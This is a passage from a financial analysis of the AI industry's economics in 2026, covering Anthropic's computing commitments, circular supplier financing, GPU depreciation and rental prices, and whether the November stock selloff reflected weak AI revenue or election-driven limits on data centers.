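| $290bn | implied by Apollo's growth rates | 2.3 to 2.6 times |

The top two rows are limits rather than estimates because the labs' own revenue is too narrow a base for the whole industry. If the true figure is nearer $200 billion than $290 billion, AI revenue has to roughly triple in each of the next two years. In the year to the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, but OpenAI's only just tripled, from a larger base.

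### How much of the backlog rests on two customers

Backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the seller has not yet earned. Cloud companies cite it as proof that their data centers will have customers. Anthropic's filing describes some of those contracts from the customer's side.

Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). In late September, *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) described $518 billion of computing commitments in an earlier version of the prospectus. The two totals may not cover the same contracts, but the commitments have grown much faster than the revenue.

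Google is one of the largest beneficiaries. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, roughly a year of Google Cloud's sales at the current pace. Anthropic has also pledged at least $110 billion to Amazon through 2036. Spread evenly, that is $11 billion a year, or 6 percent of AWS's current sales, so Amazon's existing business depends much less on the contract than one might assume from the full amount.

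Some of these contracts require Anthropic to pay for a minimum amount even if it doesn't use the capacity. Before the November 10 amendment, the contracts totaled $895.4 billion, of which about $213.8 billion carried a right to terminate or conditions that had to be met before the arrangement began, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Suppliers can therefore be reasonably sure of about three-quarters of the money, if Anthropic can pay. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments because the contracts for them don't fix a dollar amount.

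Anthropic's customers had committed to $13.8 billion in future spending at the end of September, or about two months of revenue at October's pace. Anthropic owes its suppliers 65 times as much. Most of its customers pay for what they use and could leave within weeks, while some of its computing contracts run until 2045.

The near-term payments look manageable. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, less than its current run rate, and it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit before its share sale. The strain comes in the following three and a quarter years, when its commitments average about $116 billion a year. If computing still took 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of yearly revenue to support those commitments, two and a half times its October run rate. A company that has just grown twelvefold could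 plausibly reach that by 2028, but its suppliers would quickly notice a shortfall.

OpenAI's suppliers depend on a customer that loses money. SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building a site in Ohio meant to hold 8 gigawatts of AI computing, with OpenAI as the tenant. Nvidia is supplying the chips and has also guaranteed a lease worth on the order of $100 billion, according to 第一财经's *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (2026). Because OpenAI's quarterly loss is larger than its revenue, the lease would be hard to finance on its accounts alone, which is presumably why the landlord wanted Nvidia's guarantee.

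### When suppliers finance their own customers

In a circular deal, a supplier gives money to a customer, and the customer uses it to buy from the supplier. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of profit. Its cash has fallen by $4 billion, and it owns a stake in the lab.

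If the lab sells $15 billion of AI services with those chips, the stake is probably worth what the chipmaker paid, and the arrangement is ordinary supplier finance, much like car and aircraft makers lending to their buyers. If the lab finds no customers, the stake becomes worthless and the chipmaker records a $10 billion loss, years after its shareholders welcomed the $6 billion profit. The early revenue was inflated in the sense that it looked like demand from a customer spending its own money, and investors may have expected it to repeat.

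Any such deal should be judged by whether the customer could have paid without the supplier's money, and so far Anthropic could have. It has raised $141 billion, including roughly $18 billion from Amazon, and still had $131 billion of it in October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Payments from customers have covered its running costs this year. Ehsan is right that some of the money Amazon and Alphabet put into Anthropic returns as cloud spending, but given these figures the amount must be small.

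Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices agreed to invest $26 billion in Anthropic's share sale, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. That is 37 percent of what Anthropic owes for the following twelve months. All four companies sell computing or chips, so if Anthropic's revenue stalled as its commitments came due, it could end up paying its suppliers partly with their own money.

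The suppliers also have reasons to invest besides selling computing. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are each worth more than $100 billion, several times what Amazon paid. The investments give suppliers little control, since Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners". Anthropic also had plenty of other buyers. The company and its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or $93.5 billion in all.

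OpenAI fits the circular description better. Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI and is its largest cloud supplier. OpenAI paid Microsoft more in 2025 than it earned from all its customers, so investors must have supplied at least some of the money for those bills and for everything else OpenAI spent. To the extent that the money came from outside investors, Microsoft received new cash rather than its own money back. But that cash wasn't end-user revenue, and it will stop if those investors no longer fund OpenAI.

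Nvidia pays nothing under its guarantees unless the tenant fails to pay, so the risk is easy to overlook. If Nvidia had to honor the Ohio guarantee in full, it could pay more than it earned from selling chips to the site.

### Who the final customers are

Anthropic's customer records are the most detailed recent evidence on whether businesses value AI enough to keep paying for it. In the year to September, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier. Together they spent $26.1 billion, which was 74 percent of the total and averaged $2.2 million per customer. About 250 of them spent more than $10 million each.

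The other 26 percent came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of $230 a year, just under the $240 that a $20 monthly subscription costs.

The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue over nine months but only 21 percent in the third quarter, so the business is becoming less dependent on them. That doesn't prove the revenue is secure, because customer counts don't show how customers fund their spending. A fall in AI shares would hurt a start-up spending venture capital before it hurt a bank paying out of its profits.

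Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that last year's customers now spend, in total, about nine times what they spent then. Retention can be this high even if most customers leave. If ten customers each paid $1 million last year, and six left while the other four now pay $22.5 million each, retention is 900 percent. The measure is good evidence that some companies have found uses worth paying far more for, but we can learn little from it about how many tried AI and gave up.

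Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations cut their use of AI coding tools because usage charges had become too expensive. Forrester doesn't say how many did so, and Anthropic's growth implies that they are a minority. Their cuts are still a warning, because when fees rise with use, a finance department can quickly save money by limiting use.

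Customers can also switch suppliers. Sacra notes that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models appear. Spellbook, which makes contract review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. This switching makes each lab's revenue less reliable but doesn't reduce the industry's total.

Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. At October's revenue pace, that share would come to $4 billion to $6 billion a year, and stricter enforcement would remove some of it.

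There is less evidence of what customers get for their money. The accounting firm PwC reportedly cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, but that is a single process, and PwC also sells Claude projects to its clients. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, though many of them may rarely use it.

### Why forecasts for 2030 differ so much

UBS expects AI revenue to pass $3.1 trillion in 2030, nearly five times Zandi's forecast of $660 billion. UBS assumes slower growth than Zandi, 30 percent a year compared with 35 percent, so its forecast is higher entirely because it starts from a much larger revenue figure.

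UBS presumably starts higher because it includes sales by chipmakers and cloud companies. Its growth path puts AI revenue at about $1.1 trillion in 2026, and capital spending alone is close to $1 trillion that year. If it does include those sales, a hyperscaler that orders more chips raises AI revenue even if no customer ever uses them. A forecast built this way can't show whether the spending will pay off, because it counts the spending as revenue.

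Applying each growth rate to the same starting points gives a fairer comparison.

| Yearly growth | 2030 revenue, from $200bn in 2026 | 2030 revenue, from $290bn in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (UBS) | $570bn | $830bn |
| 35% (Zandi) | $660bn | $960bn |
| 60% | $1,310bn | $1,900bn |

UBS is slightly more cautious than Zandi about growth, although it is usually quoted as the optimist. End-user revenue doesn't reach $1.5 trillion by 2030 at either growth rate, and it comes close only in the 60 percent row.

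Gartner's ceiling of $3.6 trillion covers several years. Zandi's forecast adds up to about $2.0 trillion from 2026 to 2030, so if Gartner counts the same years, its ceiling is well above his total, although Gartner predicts a far larger shortfall. The two disagree mainly about how much revenue the industry needs. Bain's estimate is higher still, at $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031 from uses of AI it can already identify. Extending Zandi's growth to 2031 gives about $890 billion, roughly a quarter below the bottom of that range.

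## How long the chips keep earning, and at what price

Revenue that arrives in 2030 can help pay for chips bought in 2026 only if those chips are still earning money then. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and newer chips may make it outdated before its owners have repaid the debt. Two people who agree about demand can still disagree about whether the spending will pay off if one expects six years of rent from each chip and the other expects three.

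Servers and network equipment made up about 60 percent of Alphabet's technical infrastructure at the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools (2026), which extracts figures from company filings. Another $78.6 billion of assets were not yet in service, so their cost had not begun to reduce Alphabet's profit.

### Physical, accounting and earning life

Much of the dispute over how long chips last comes from people confusing three different lifespans. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner charges its cost against profit. Its earning life ends when customers no longer pay enough to make running it worthwhile.

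The evidence on how long the chips physically last favors the companies. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports how often staff replaced GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) on one American research cluster. They replaced 0.36 percent of the A100s and 0.82 percent of the newer H100s per year, but those rates rest on only six replaced cards. Better evidence comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran 27,756 V100s, a chip older than the A100, at over 80 percent utilization for five and a half years. Only 0.4 percent of them ever had a serious memory error. A widely quoted failure rate of 9 percent a year, from a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s, counts interruptions, most of which a restart fixes.

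Cloud companies have also kept chips for a long time. Microsoft retired its V100s eight years after the chip's launch, and Google shut down its last P100s in September, nine years after theirs. A chip bought two years after launch served two years less.

A chip's earning life is harder to estimate. Fortune (2026) reports that investment manager Chris Brightman considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. He thinks this happens well before the five or six years assumed in the companies' accounts. An owner can still have good reason to run a chip that is obsolete by this test, because switching it off wouldn't recover the purchase price.

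### What the companies assume

The companies don't report AI chips separately from other servers. The table uses figures from their latest annual reports, as compiled in *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026).

| Company | Assumed life of servers | Latest change | Effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | six years, or five for some | some cut from six to five, January 2025 | depreciation up $1.4bn |
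| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | most extended to 5.5, January 2025 | depreciation down $2.92bn |
| Alphabet | generally six years | none stated | – |
| Microsoft | two to six years | none stated | – |
| CoreWeave | six years | extended from five, January 2023 | expenses down $20m |

Microsoft extended its estimate of server life from four years to six in 2022, and Oracle extended its own from four to five in 2023, according to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025). CTech reports that Meta has also extended its estimate for some non-AI servers to seven years.

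On the same day, Amazon shortened its estimate of its equipment's useful life and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of technological change, particularly in AI. Meta's change added $2.59 billion to its 2025 profit. Both estimates could be right, since Meta used its chips for its own products and did not have to compete for rental customers.

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips. If it depreciates them evenly over six years, it records an expense of $16.7 billion a year. If it uses three years, the annual expense is $33.3 billion. The shorter schedule lowers profit by $16.7 billion in each of the first three years and raises it by the same amount in each of the next three. The total expense is $100 billion either way, so a wrong estimate of the chips' useful life, on its own, only shifts profit between years.

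The company loses real money if the chips stop earning after three years, because it has to buy a second set to stay in business. At the same price per set, six years of computing then costs $200 billion.

Neoclouds have the least room for error about how long chips last. CoreWeave owns $46.7 billion of property and equipment, mostly chips (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). Depreciated over six years, that is about $7.8 billion a year. Over three years it is $15.6 billion, well above CoreWeave's annualized second-quarter revenue of $10.3 billion. Revenue should grow as the rest of the equipment comes into use, but a three-year life would still be ruinous for a company that already spends $640 million a quarter on interest.

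### Burry's charge and the replies

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the large technology companies of depreciating their servers over too many years. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", according to *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026). Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and Burry thinks a chip's real economic life is closer to two or three years. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

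Nvidia replied that its customers assume useful lives of four to six years because that is how long they have seen the chips last and stay in use, according to the National Law Review. A month earlier, Alphabet's head of infrastructure had said the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully utilized. At a conference on November 18, 2026, Microsoft's Nadella said better software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

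"Fraud" is too strong, because the companies publish how long they assume their equipment will last and how profit is affected when they change that assumption. But the amount in question has grown since Burry made his estimate. If about $450 billion of this year's spending goes on computing equipment, cutting its life from six years to three would add $75 billion a year to depreciation. For this year's purchases alone, that comes to $150 billion over 2027 and 2028, nearly as much as Burry's whole estimate.

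Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that even if old chips still work, the accounting may be wrong or the investment may not earn enough. A company can choose a sensible accounting life for a chip that was a bad purchase.

Zeoli makes a different objection, that companies record the same depreciation every year although a chip earns most when it is new. An H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned about $32,500 in its first year after running costs. In its sixth year it will probably earn about $12,000. The depreciation is $6,667 in both years.

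A company that is growing quickly owns mostly young chips, which makes its margins look better than they will later. Zeoli estimates that depreciation takes 31 percent of the cash earned by a fleet that grows by 50 percent a year, and 40 percent once the fleet stops growing. Profit margins could therefore fall by about nine percentage points just because a company bought fewer chips. This is a good reason to discount somewhat the high margins at AWS and Google Cloud, which are the optimists' best evidence.

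### What older chips rent for

Rental prices are the most direct evidence of how long the chips keep earning. The table gives Zeoli's figures for renting an H100 for one hour. Spot prices are for immediate use and usually differ from one-year contract prices, so the two series are not directly comparable.

| Date | Price per hour | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | more than $8.00 | rental |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot |
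| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| September 14, 2026 | $2.75 | spot |

Burry made his charge just after the price of one-year contracts reached its lowest point. The price rose 38 percent over the next five months, which SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes largely to a surge in demand for AI coding tools and open models. CoreWeave's average H100 price ended 2025 within 10 percent of where it began, and its A100 price rose, according to the company's *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). By the following August, its chief executive, Michael Intrator, was telling analysts that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier.

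CoreWeave stands to gain from that claim, but Duprey reports that Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking company Silicon Data, also found that rents for certain older chips were rising. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, said in August that Nvidia's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve".

Rents have still fallen over the longer term. An H100 rents for about a third of its 2023 price. An A100, which Amazon rented out for $4.10 an hour in 2020, now rents for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18 percent a year. It costs about $0.40 an hour to run, so its owner still makes money on it. In August CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that lasts until 2029, when the chip's design will be nine years old.

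Whether a chip repays its cost depends on its rent as much as its life. Take Zeoli's $40,000 H100, rented for 6,132 hours a year (70 percent of the time) with running costs of $0.40 an hour. If investors require a 10 percent return, the average rent has to be:

| Years the chip earns | Hourly rent needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | $3.02 |
| 4 | $2.46 |
| 5 | $2.12 |
| 6 | $1.90 |
| 8 | $1.62 |

The chip needs to earn for a little over four years at March's contract price of $2.35, and for more than seven at the October 2025 price of $1.70. A few months of rising rents therefore helped owners as much as three extra years of chip life would have, and a similar fall would hurt them as much.

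Current rents depend heavily on scarcity. Kress expects supply to limit Nvidia's sales at least until the company's fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028. New equipment has also become more expensive, and CoreWeave passes higher component costs on to customers, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog*. Higher prices for new chips make older ones a better value. Duprey warns that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips.

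Nvidia's B200 rented for $0.28 an hour more than the older H200 in November 2025 and $1.80 more in 2026. Tunguz sees the wider gap as a sign of aging, but it is weak evidence that the H200 is losing value, because the gap also widens when both rents rise and the B200's rises faster.

### Resale values and write-downs

Resale prices would be another check on the accounts. Individual cards do trade, but few installed AI chips are resold. According to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a whole rack is worth more in place, already connected to power and cooling, and CoreWeave's credit agreements forbid it to sell its servers in the ordinary course of business. The prices customers pay when their original contracts expire will be a better test. CoreWeave says it has been getting good prices for older chips at that point, but it raised its prices by 25 percent in July, and any renewals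 since then reflect a very tight market.

Amazon is the clearest example of a company admitting that its equipment aged faster than planned. It retired some servers early and took a charge of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, with another $600 million expected in 2025, according to Behind the Balance Sheet. The two amounts together equal little more than 1 percent of its 2025 capital spending. Amazon gave the same reason for the early retirements as for its shorter server lives.

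Even if no large write-downs appear elsewhere, the chips may still be earning too little. Under US rules, a company compares the book value of a group of assets with all the cash it expects from them, counting later payments in full. If chips with a book value of $60 billion are expected to bring in $65 billion over four years, the company records no loss, even though its return is only about 3 percent a year.

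### Moving old chips to easier work, or replacing them

The companies expect to use chips for easier work as the chips age. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of the newest chips working together, but older chips can often be used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that this reuse makes chips useful for two to three times as long.

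Some evidence suggests this is happening. Annual bookings for CoreWeave's service for running customers' models grew from $1 million to more than $100 million within months, and older chips can supply the service as their first contracts expire, according to Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026*. Providers expect inference to eventually bring in more revenue than training, though S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) cautions that it is expensive to provide.

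Scarce electricity is the main objection. If a site can't get more power, its old chips use electricity that new ones could use to do more work. The owner might then scrap a chip that still works and covers its running costs.

By a rough calculation, replacing an A100 with one of the chips in Nvidia's GB300 racks makes sense only if the new chip rents for more than about $7 an hour. Zeoli puts an A100's electricity at $0.05 an hour, which is about 0.6 kilowatts at $80 per megawatt-hour. At a rent of $1.25 an hour, the A100 earns about $2 per kilowatt-hour. The GB300 chip draws about 2.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so it would have to rent for about $5 an hour to earn as much from the same power. It needs another $2 an hour to pay for itself, even if it never sits idle. If the A100's rent fell to $0.60, the threshold would drop to about $4.40.

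Power shortages can also help old chips keep earning, because they delay new data centers and keep rents up for everything already running. New chips need denser power supplies and often liquid cooling, so they may not fit existing buildings, which Van Nieuwerburgh warns can be costly to convert. Old chips may then stay in service longer, but the building could become outdated years before its loans are due.

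### When cheaper AI brings in more money

A chip's rent depends on what customers will pay for the work it does, and the cost of that work keeps falling. Running the same model on the same H100 costs about two-thirds less than in 2023 because the chip is cheaper to rent. Better software lowers the cost further. Mark Zuckerberg expects Muse, Meta's AI agent for personal tasks, to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Meta is also preparing smaller models meant to match its best current one at lower cost. Meta needs these forecasts to come true because Muse can't become profitable at its present cost.

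Use has so far grown faster than prices have fallen, at least at Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue grew 47 percent, and would have grown about 52 percent without price cuts and discounts. The higher figure is a fair estimate of how much customers' use grew. The ninefold rise in existing customers' spending over a year also suggests that use outpaced price cuts.

If the price of a task falls by 90 percent, customers have to buy ten times as many for revenue to stay the same. Revenue doubles if they buy 20 times as many and halves if they buy only five times as many.

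Lower prices are likely to raise revenue when they make new uses affordable. A company that could not justify paying an AI agent $50 to check each contract might have it check every contract at $5. Lower prices are likely to reduce revenue when customers already have what they need. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day won't ask a hundred just because each one costs less.

Muse could need far more computing even as it becomes cheaper to run. More than 10 million people have set it up, and Meta is building capacity for over a billion. If the number of users grew a hundredfold and Muse became ten times as efficient, it would still need ten times the computing, assuming each person used it as much as now. Most of those people will pay nothing. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on the purchases Muse helps arrange, so use will grow well before anyone knows how much revenue it brings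 in.

The cause of the price fall also matters to the owner of an old chip. Suppose the price of a task drops by 90 percent because of better software that also runs on an A100. The chip can do ten times as many tasks and earn the same $1.25 an hour, as long as there is enough demand. If the improvement comes only from newer chips, the A100 earns about $0.13 an hour for the same work. That is less than its running costs, so the owner would switch it off. Nadella's point about software therefore holds only when the improvement also runs on old chips.

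### What free models do to margins

Open-weight models put more pressure on prices because anyone can download and run them without paying the developer for each use. Recent examples include Amazon's Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and two models Meta released this autumn.

Open-weight models threaten the labs' profits first. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI application, of which the application company keeps $20, the lab $30 and the data center $50. If the application company switches to an equally good open-weight model that needs the same amount of computing, it can charge $70 and still keep $20 after paying the data center. The customer saves the $30 that went to the lab. A lab with a better model can still charge for the difference in quality, but the free model limits how much.

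Data-center owners may even gain, since customers who pay less per task may run more tasks. SemiAnalysis lists open models among the causes of this year's chip shortage. The writing-software company Grammarly and the search company You.com use CoreWeave's inference service, which also runs open-weight models.

But the labs are also among the data centers' largest customers. Free models would erode the margin Anthropic needs to pay for much of its roughly $900 billion of commitments. Ergo could bring Amazon more customers for its chips but reduce the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

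## Whether the revenue gap caused the selloff

Investors had been questioning AI's revenue for at least two years before November, so the revenue gap alone can't explain why prices fell when they did. The gap probably contributed more to October's decline than to the November 5 crash, which looks more like a reaction to fear that voters would stop data-center construction.

The Associated Press's *Wall Street shakes again as Nvidia and other jittery AI stocks swing* (2026) traces months of unstable AI share prices to "a rolling chain of worries". Investors worried first that prices had risen too far, then that high interest rates would limit borrowing for growth, and most recently that Democratic victories would bring tougher rules for data centers. Two other possible causes are a large supply of new shares and forced sales by investors who had bought shares with borrowed money.

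### When the losses came

About two-thirds of the Nasdaq Composite's decline between its October record and November 5 came before anyone knew the results of the November 3 election, which is evidence against the election as the cause of the selloff. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the index closed on November 5 at 24,315, or 11.9 percent below its record, which puts the record at about 27,600. The index had already fallen to 25,372 by the close on Election Day.

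The table divides the whole fall, from the October records to the low of November 20, into three periods.

| Period | Nasdaq Composite, points lost | Share of its fall | Share of the S&P 500's fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| October record to November 3 | about 2,230 | 45% | 27% |
| November 3 to November 13 | 236 | 5% | 1% |
| November 13 to November 20 | 2,519 | 51% | 72% |

The period that included the election results and the record one-day loss added almost nothing to the final decline, because both indexes recovered the following week. By November 13 the S&P 500 was within 0.1 percent of its Election Day close. AI shares recovered less, since part of the rebound came from other companies.

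October's decline has the strongest connection to the revenue gap. The Nasdaq 100 was already in correction on November 2. Laidley (2026) writes in *AI Stock Selloff Gains Steam on Election Fallout* that results from Alphabet and Amazon had weakened investors' enthusiasm for data center spending, and that a surge in the yields on CoreWeave's debt had helped revive their worries about AI. The results contained little bad news about demand, since cloud sales were growing quickly and cloud profit margins had risen. Investors were reacting to the capital spending needed to meet that demand, which had outgrown the cash that paid for it.

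Fear of the election could still have caused some of October's losses, because investors act on what they expect before the result is known. If restrictions would cut a chipmaker's shares from $100 to $80, and investors think the chance of restrictions is 50 percent, the shares will trade at about $90 before the vote. If the result then makes restrictions certain, the shares will fall another $10, so half the loss will have come before Election Day.

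Investors did have warning. New York's governor had signed the first statewide moratorium on data-center construction before the vote, according to The Week's *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?* In August, Bank of America strategists told clients that US shares would soar if Republicans did well in the midterms, and they were especially concerned about the race for governor of Texas, according to Zhitong Finance's *AI trading is facing a “political backlash”!*

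### Which companies fell on November 4 and 5

Share prices can help separate the fear that AI spending will be wasted from the fear that governments will stop it. Suppose a hyperscaler plans to spend $100 billion on a campus that investors expect to bring in $80 billion in today's money. If the state blocks the project, the hyperscaler's value rises by $20 billion. If investors had expected the campus to bring in $120 billion, its value would fall by $20 billion. The chipmaker loses a large order in both cases, so a fall in its shares reveals much less than the hyperscaler's share price about whether investors thought the campus was a good idea.

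The table's closing figures for November 4 come from Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief* and The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026), and those for November 5 come from Stanciuc. Stanciuc gives a range for the four hyperscalers instead of a separate figure for each.

| Company | November 4 | November 5 | Both days |
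|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +6.7% | −2% to −4% | +2% to +5% |
| Amazon | +6.1% | −2% to −4% | +2% to +4% |
| Alphabet | +3.2% | −2% to −4% | −1% to +1% |
| Meta | +1.4% | −2% to −4% | −3% to −1% |
| Nvidia | −3.2% | −9.3% | −12% |
| AMD | +1.0% | −17.3% | −16% |
| CoreWeave | −9.9% | −9.8% | −19% |
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% | −2.8% |

Reuters published slightly different numbers while the market was still open on November 5, with AMD down 15 percent and CoreWeave down 12 percent. AMD then fell further and CoreWeave recovered a little.

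Microsoft and Amazon rose over the two days, even though they are among the largest spenders on AI. On November 5, all four hyperscalers lost less than the S&P 500. If investors had suddenly decided that these companies were wasting hundreds of billions of dollars, their shares should have done worse than the average company's. The companies that did worst sell chips or rent out data centers, and they would lose the most if construction stopped. Power and cooling suppliers fit the same pattern. On November 4, the electricity generator Vistra fell 14 percent and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, fell 13 percent, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026).

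The gains on November 4 are also evidence for the revenue gap. The Times of Oman, citing CNN, reports that Amazon, Meta and Google rose because investors expected restrictions to reduce their spending on data centers and free up cash. Forced cuts benefit shareholders only if some of that spending would have earned too little. On this reading, investors feared wasteful spending and thought the election would limit it.

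That reading has two weaknesses. Apple, which is not one of the five main hyperscalers, rose 5.3 percent the same day, so part of the gain was probably shared across large technology companies. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge following midterm elections, oil plunge* (2026) reports that oil also fell more than 8 percent, which helped most of the market.

The hyperscalers could also gain from restrictions even if every planned data center were a good investment. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Data center, la stretta negli Usa fa selezione tra le Big Tech* (2026) points out that a moratorium could protect them from smaller rivals because they already have working sites, access to power and strong finances. It would also make their existing capacity scarcer and more valuable.

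The small falls among the hyperscalers on November 5 don't rule out fear of waste, either. Suppose AI accounts for a fifth of Amazon's value and all of CoreWeave's. If investors decide that AI businesses are worth 10 percent less, Amazon should fall 2 percent and CoreWeave 10 percent, which is close to what happened. CoreWeave's debts would make its fall larger. Investors who expect poor returns also expect hyperscalers to cancel chip orders eventually, so chipmakers should fall under either explanation. Because both fears would affect the same companies in the same order, prices alone can't show which one caused the selloff.

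### How much the election could explain

Voters passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing data-center construction, Gioino reports. The governors' races may matter more, because a state can delay many projects at once. Keith Parker, a strategist at UBS, told clients that candidates who favored pausing data centers had won in several states, including Texas. He expected state regulation to have the largest effect on shares.

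UBS estimated that pauses could threaten around 30 percent of the US data-center capacity expected to open in 2028. Dan Ives, an analyst usually optimistic about technology shares, expected at least 10 percent of the country's 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centers, or roughly 80 to 100 sites, to disappear. Up to 20 percent could face much longer reviews, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026).

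These estimates are serious, but they seem too small to justify the price falls by themselves. According to Goldman Sachs' figures, the United States accounts for about 58 percent of worldwide AI investment this year. If capacity is divided the same way, losing 30 percent of American additions would remove about 17 percent of the world's additions in 2028. A chipmaker worth 20 times its yearly profit would lose less than 1 percent of its value if its profit fell by 17 percent for one year. For restrictions alone to justify Nvidia's one-day fall of 9.3 percent, investors would have to expect its profit to be about 9 percent lower every year from then on.

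Some of the lost construction could also move abroad, and the chipmakers would still get the orders. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said on November 4 that building in the United States would be harder and that every hyperscaler was considering other countries.

Restrictions could have a larger effect if they changed the long-term path of spending. Ives now expects growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027, not in 2028 or 2029 as he had thought. He still expects the total to exceed $1 trillion in 2027. Chipmakers' share prices depend heavily on orders after 2027, so an earlier peak could justify a much larger fall than one year of delays would.

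Neoclouds are more exposed than chipmakers. Gioino notes that slower permits in Texas would hurt CoreWeave before the hyperscalers that rent from it. A neocloud may already have borrowed to buy chips when a permit is delayed. It owes interest on the loan but can't collect rent until the chips are running, and the hyperscaler pays nothing until the neocloud delivers. A delay of a few months that only inconveniences the hyperscaler can therefore be dangerous for the neocloud.

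The timing of the selloff is harder to explain. Investors knew the election results before trading opened on Wednesday, November 4, yet the S&P 500 rose 1.6 percent that day and fell 4.4 percent the next. Commentators attributed both moves to the election, saying on Wednesday that a divided government would reduce uncertainty and on Thursday that Democratic governors would halt the AI boom.

Several things did change overnight. South Korea's market fell 5.28 percent, Arm and Qualcomm dropped after weak results in the technology sector, and Powell McCormick's comments suggested that the hyperscalers were taking the restrictions seriously. Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at Truist Advisory Services, called the week's swings a knee-jerk reaction. The recovery by November 13 supports his view, at least for the market as a whole.

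### Interest rates and CoreWeave's debt

The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell on both days of the crash. On November 5 it went from 4.90 to 4.84 percent as investors bought safer assets. Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce what future profits are worth today, but if they had caused the crash, the yield should have jumped as shares fell.

Higher US interest rates had already hurt neoclouds. Reuters reports that worries about their financing had grown since rates rose in late summer. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius lost at least half their value between October 6 and November 5, so most of that loss came before the election.

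The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years also reached a record on November 5. This insurance, called a credit default swap, is priced as a percentage of the insured debt per year. At a price of 6 percent, for example, an investor would pay $600,000 a year to insure $10 million of bonds. If the bonds were worth 40 percent of face value after a default, the insurer would lose $6 million, so it would break even if the chance of default were about 10 percent a year.

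The record is useful evidence because lenders have less reason than shareholders to care whether AI will be enormously profitable, and mainly want to know whether the borrower can pay. But swap prices can also rise because share prices have fallen, since a lower share price makes it harder for a company to raise money by selling shares. CoreWeave's October debt troubles are therefore better evidence of an independent credit problem than the November record, which came during a stock market crash.

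Neither shows exactly what worried the lenders. CoreWeave could fail to pay because customers want less computing, because its sites open late, or because it has to replace old loans with more expensive ones. Only the first is a shortage of AI demand, and the other two could ruin a neocloud even if AI revenue kept growing quickly.

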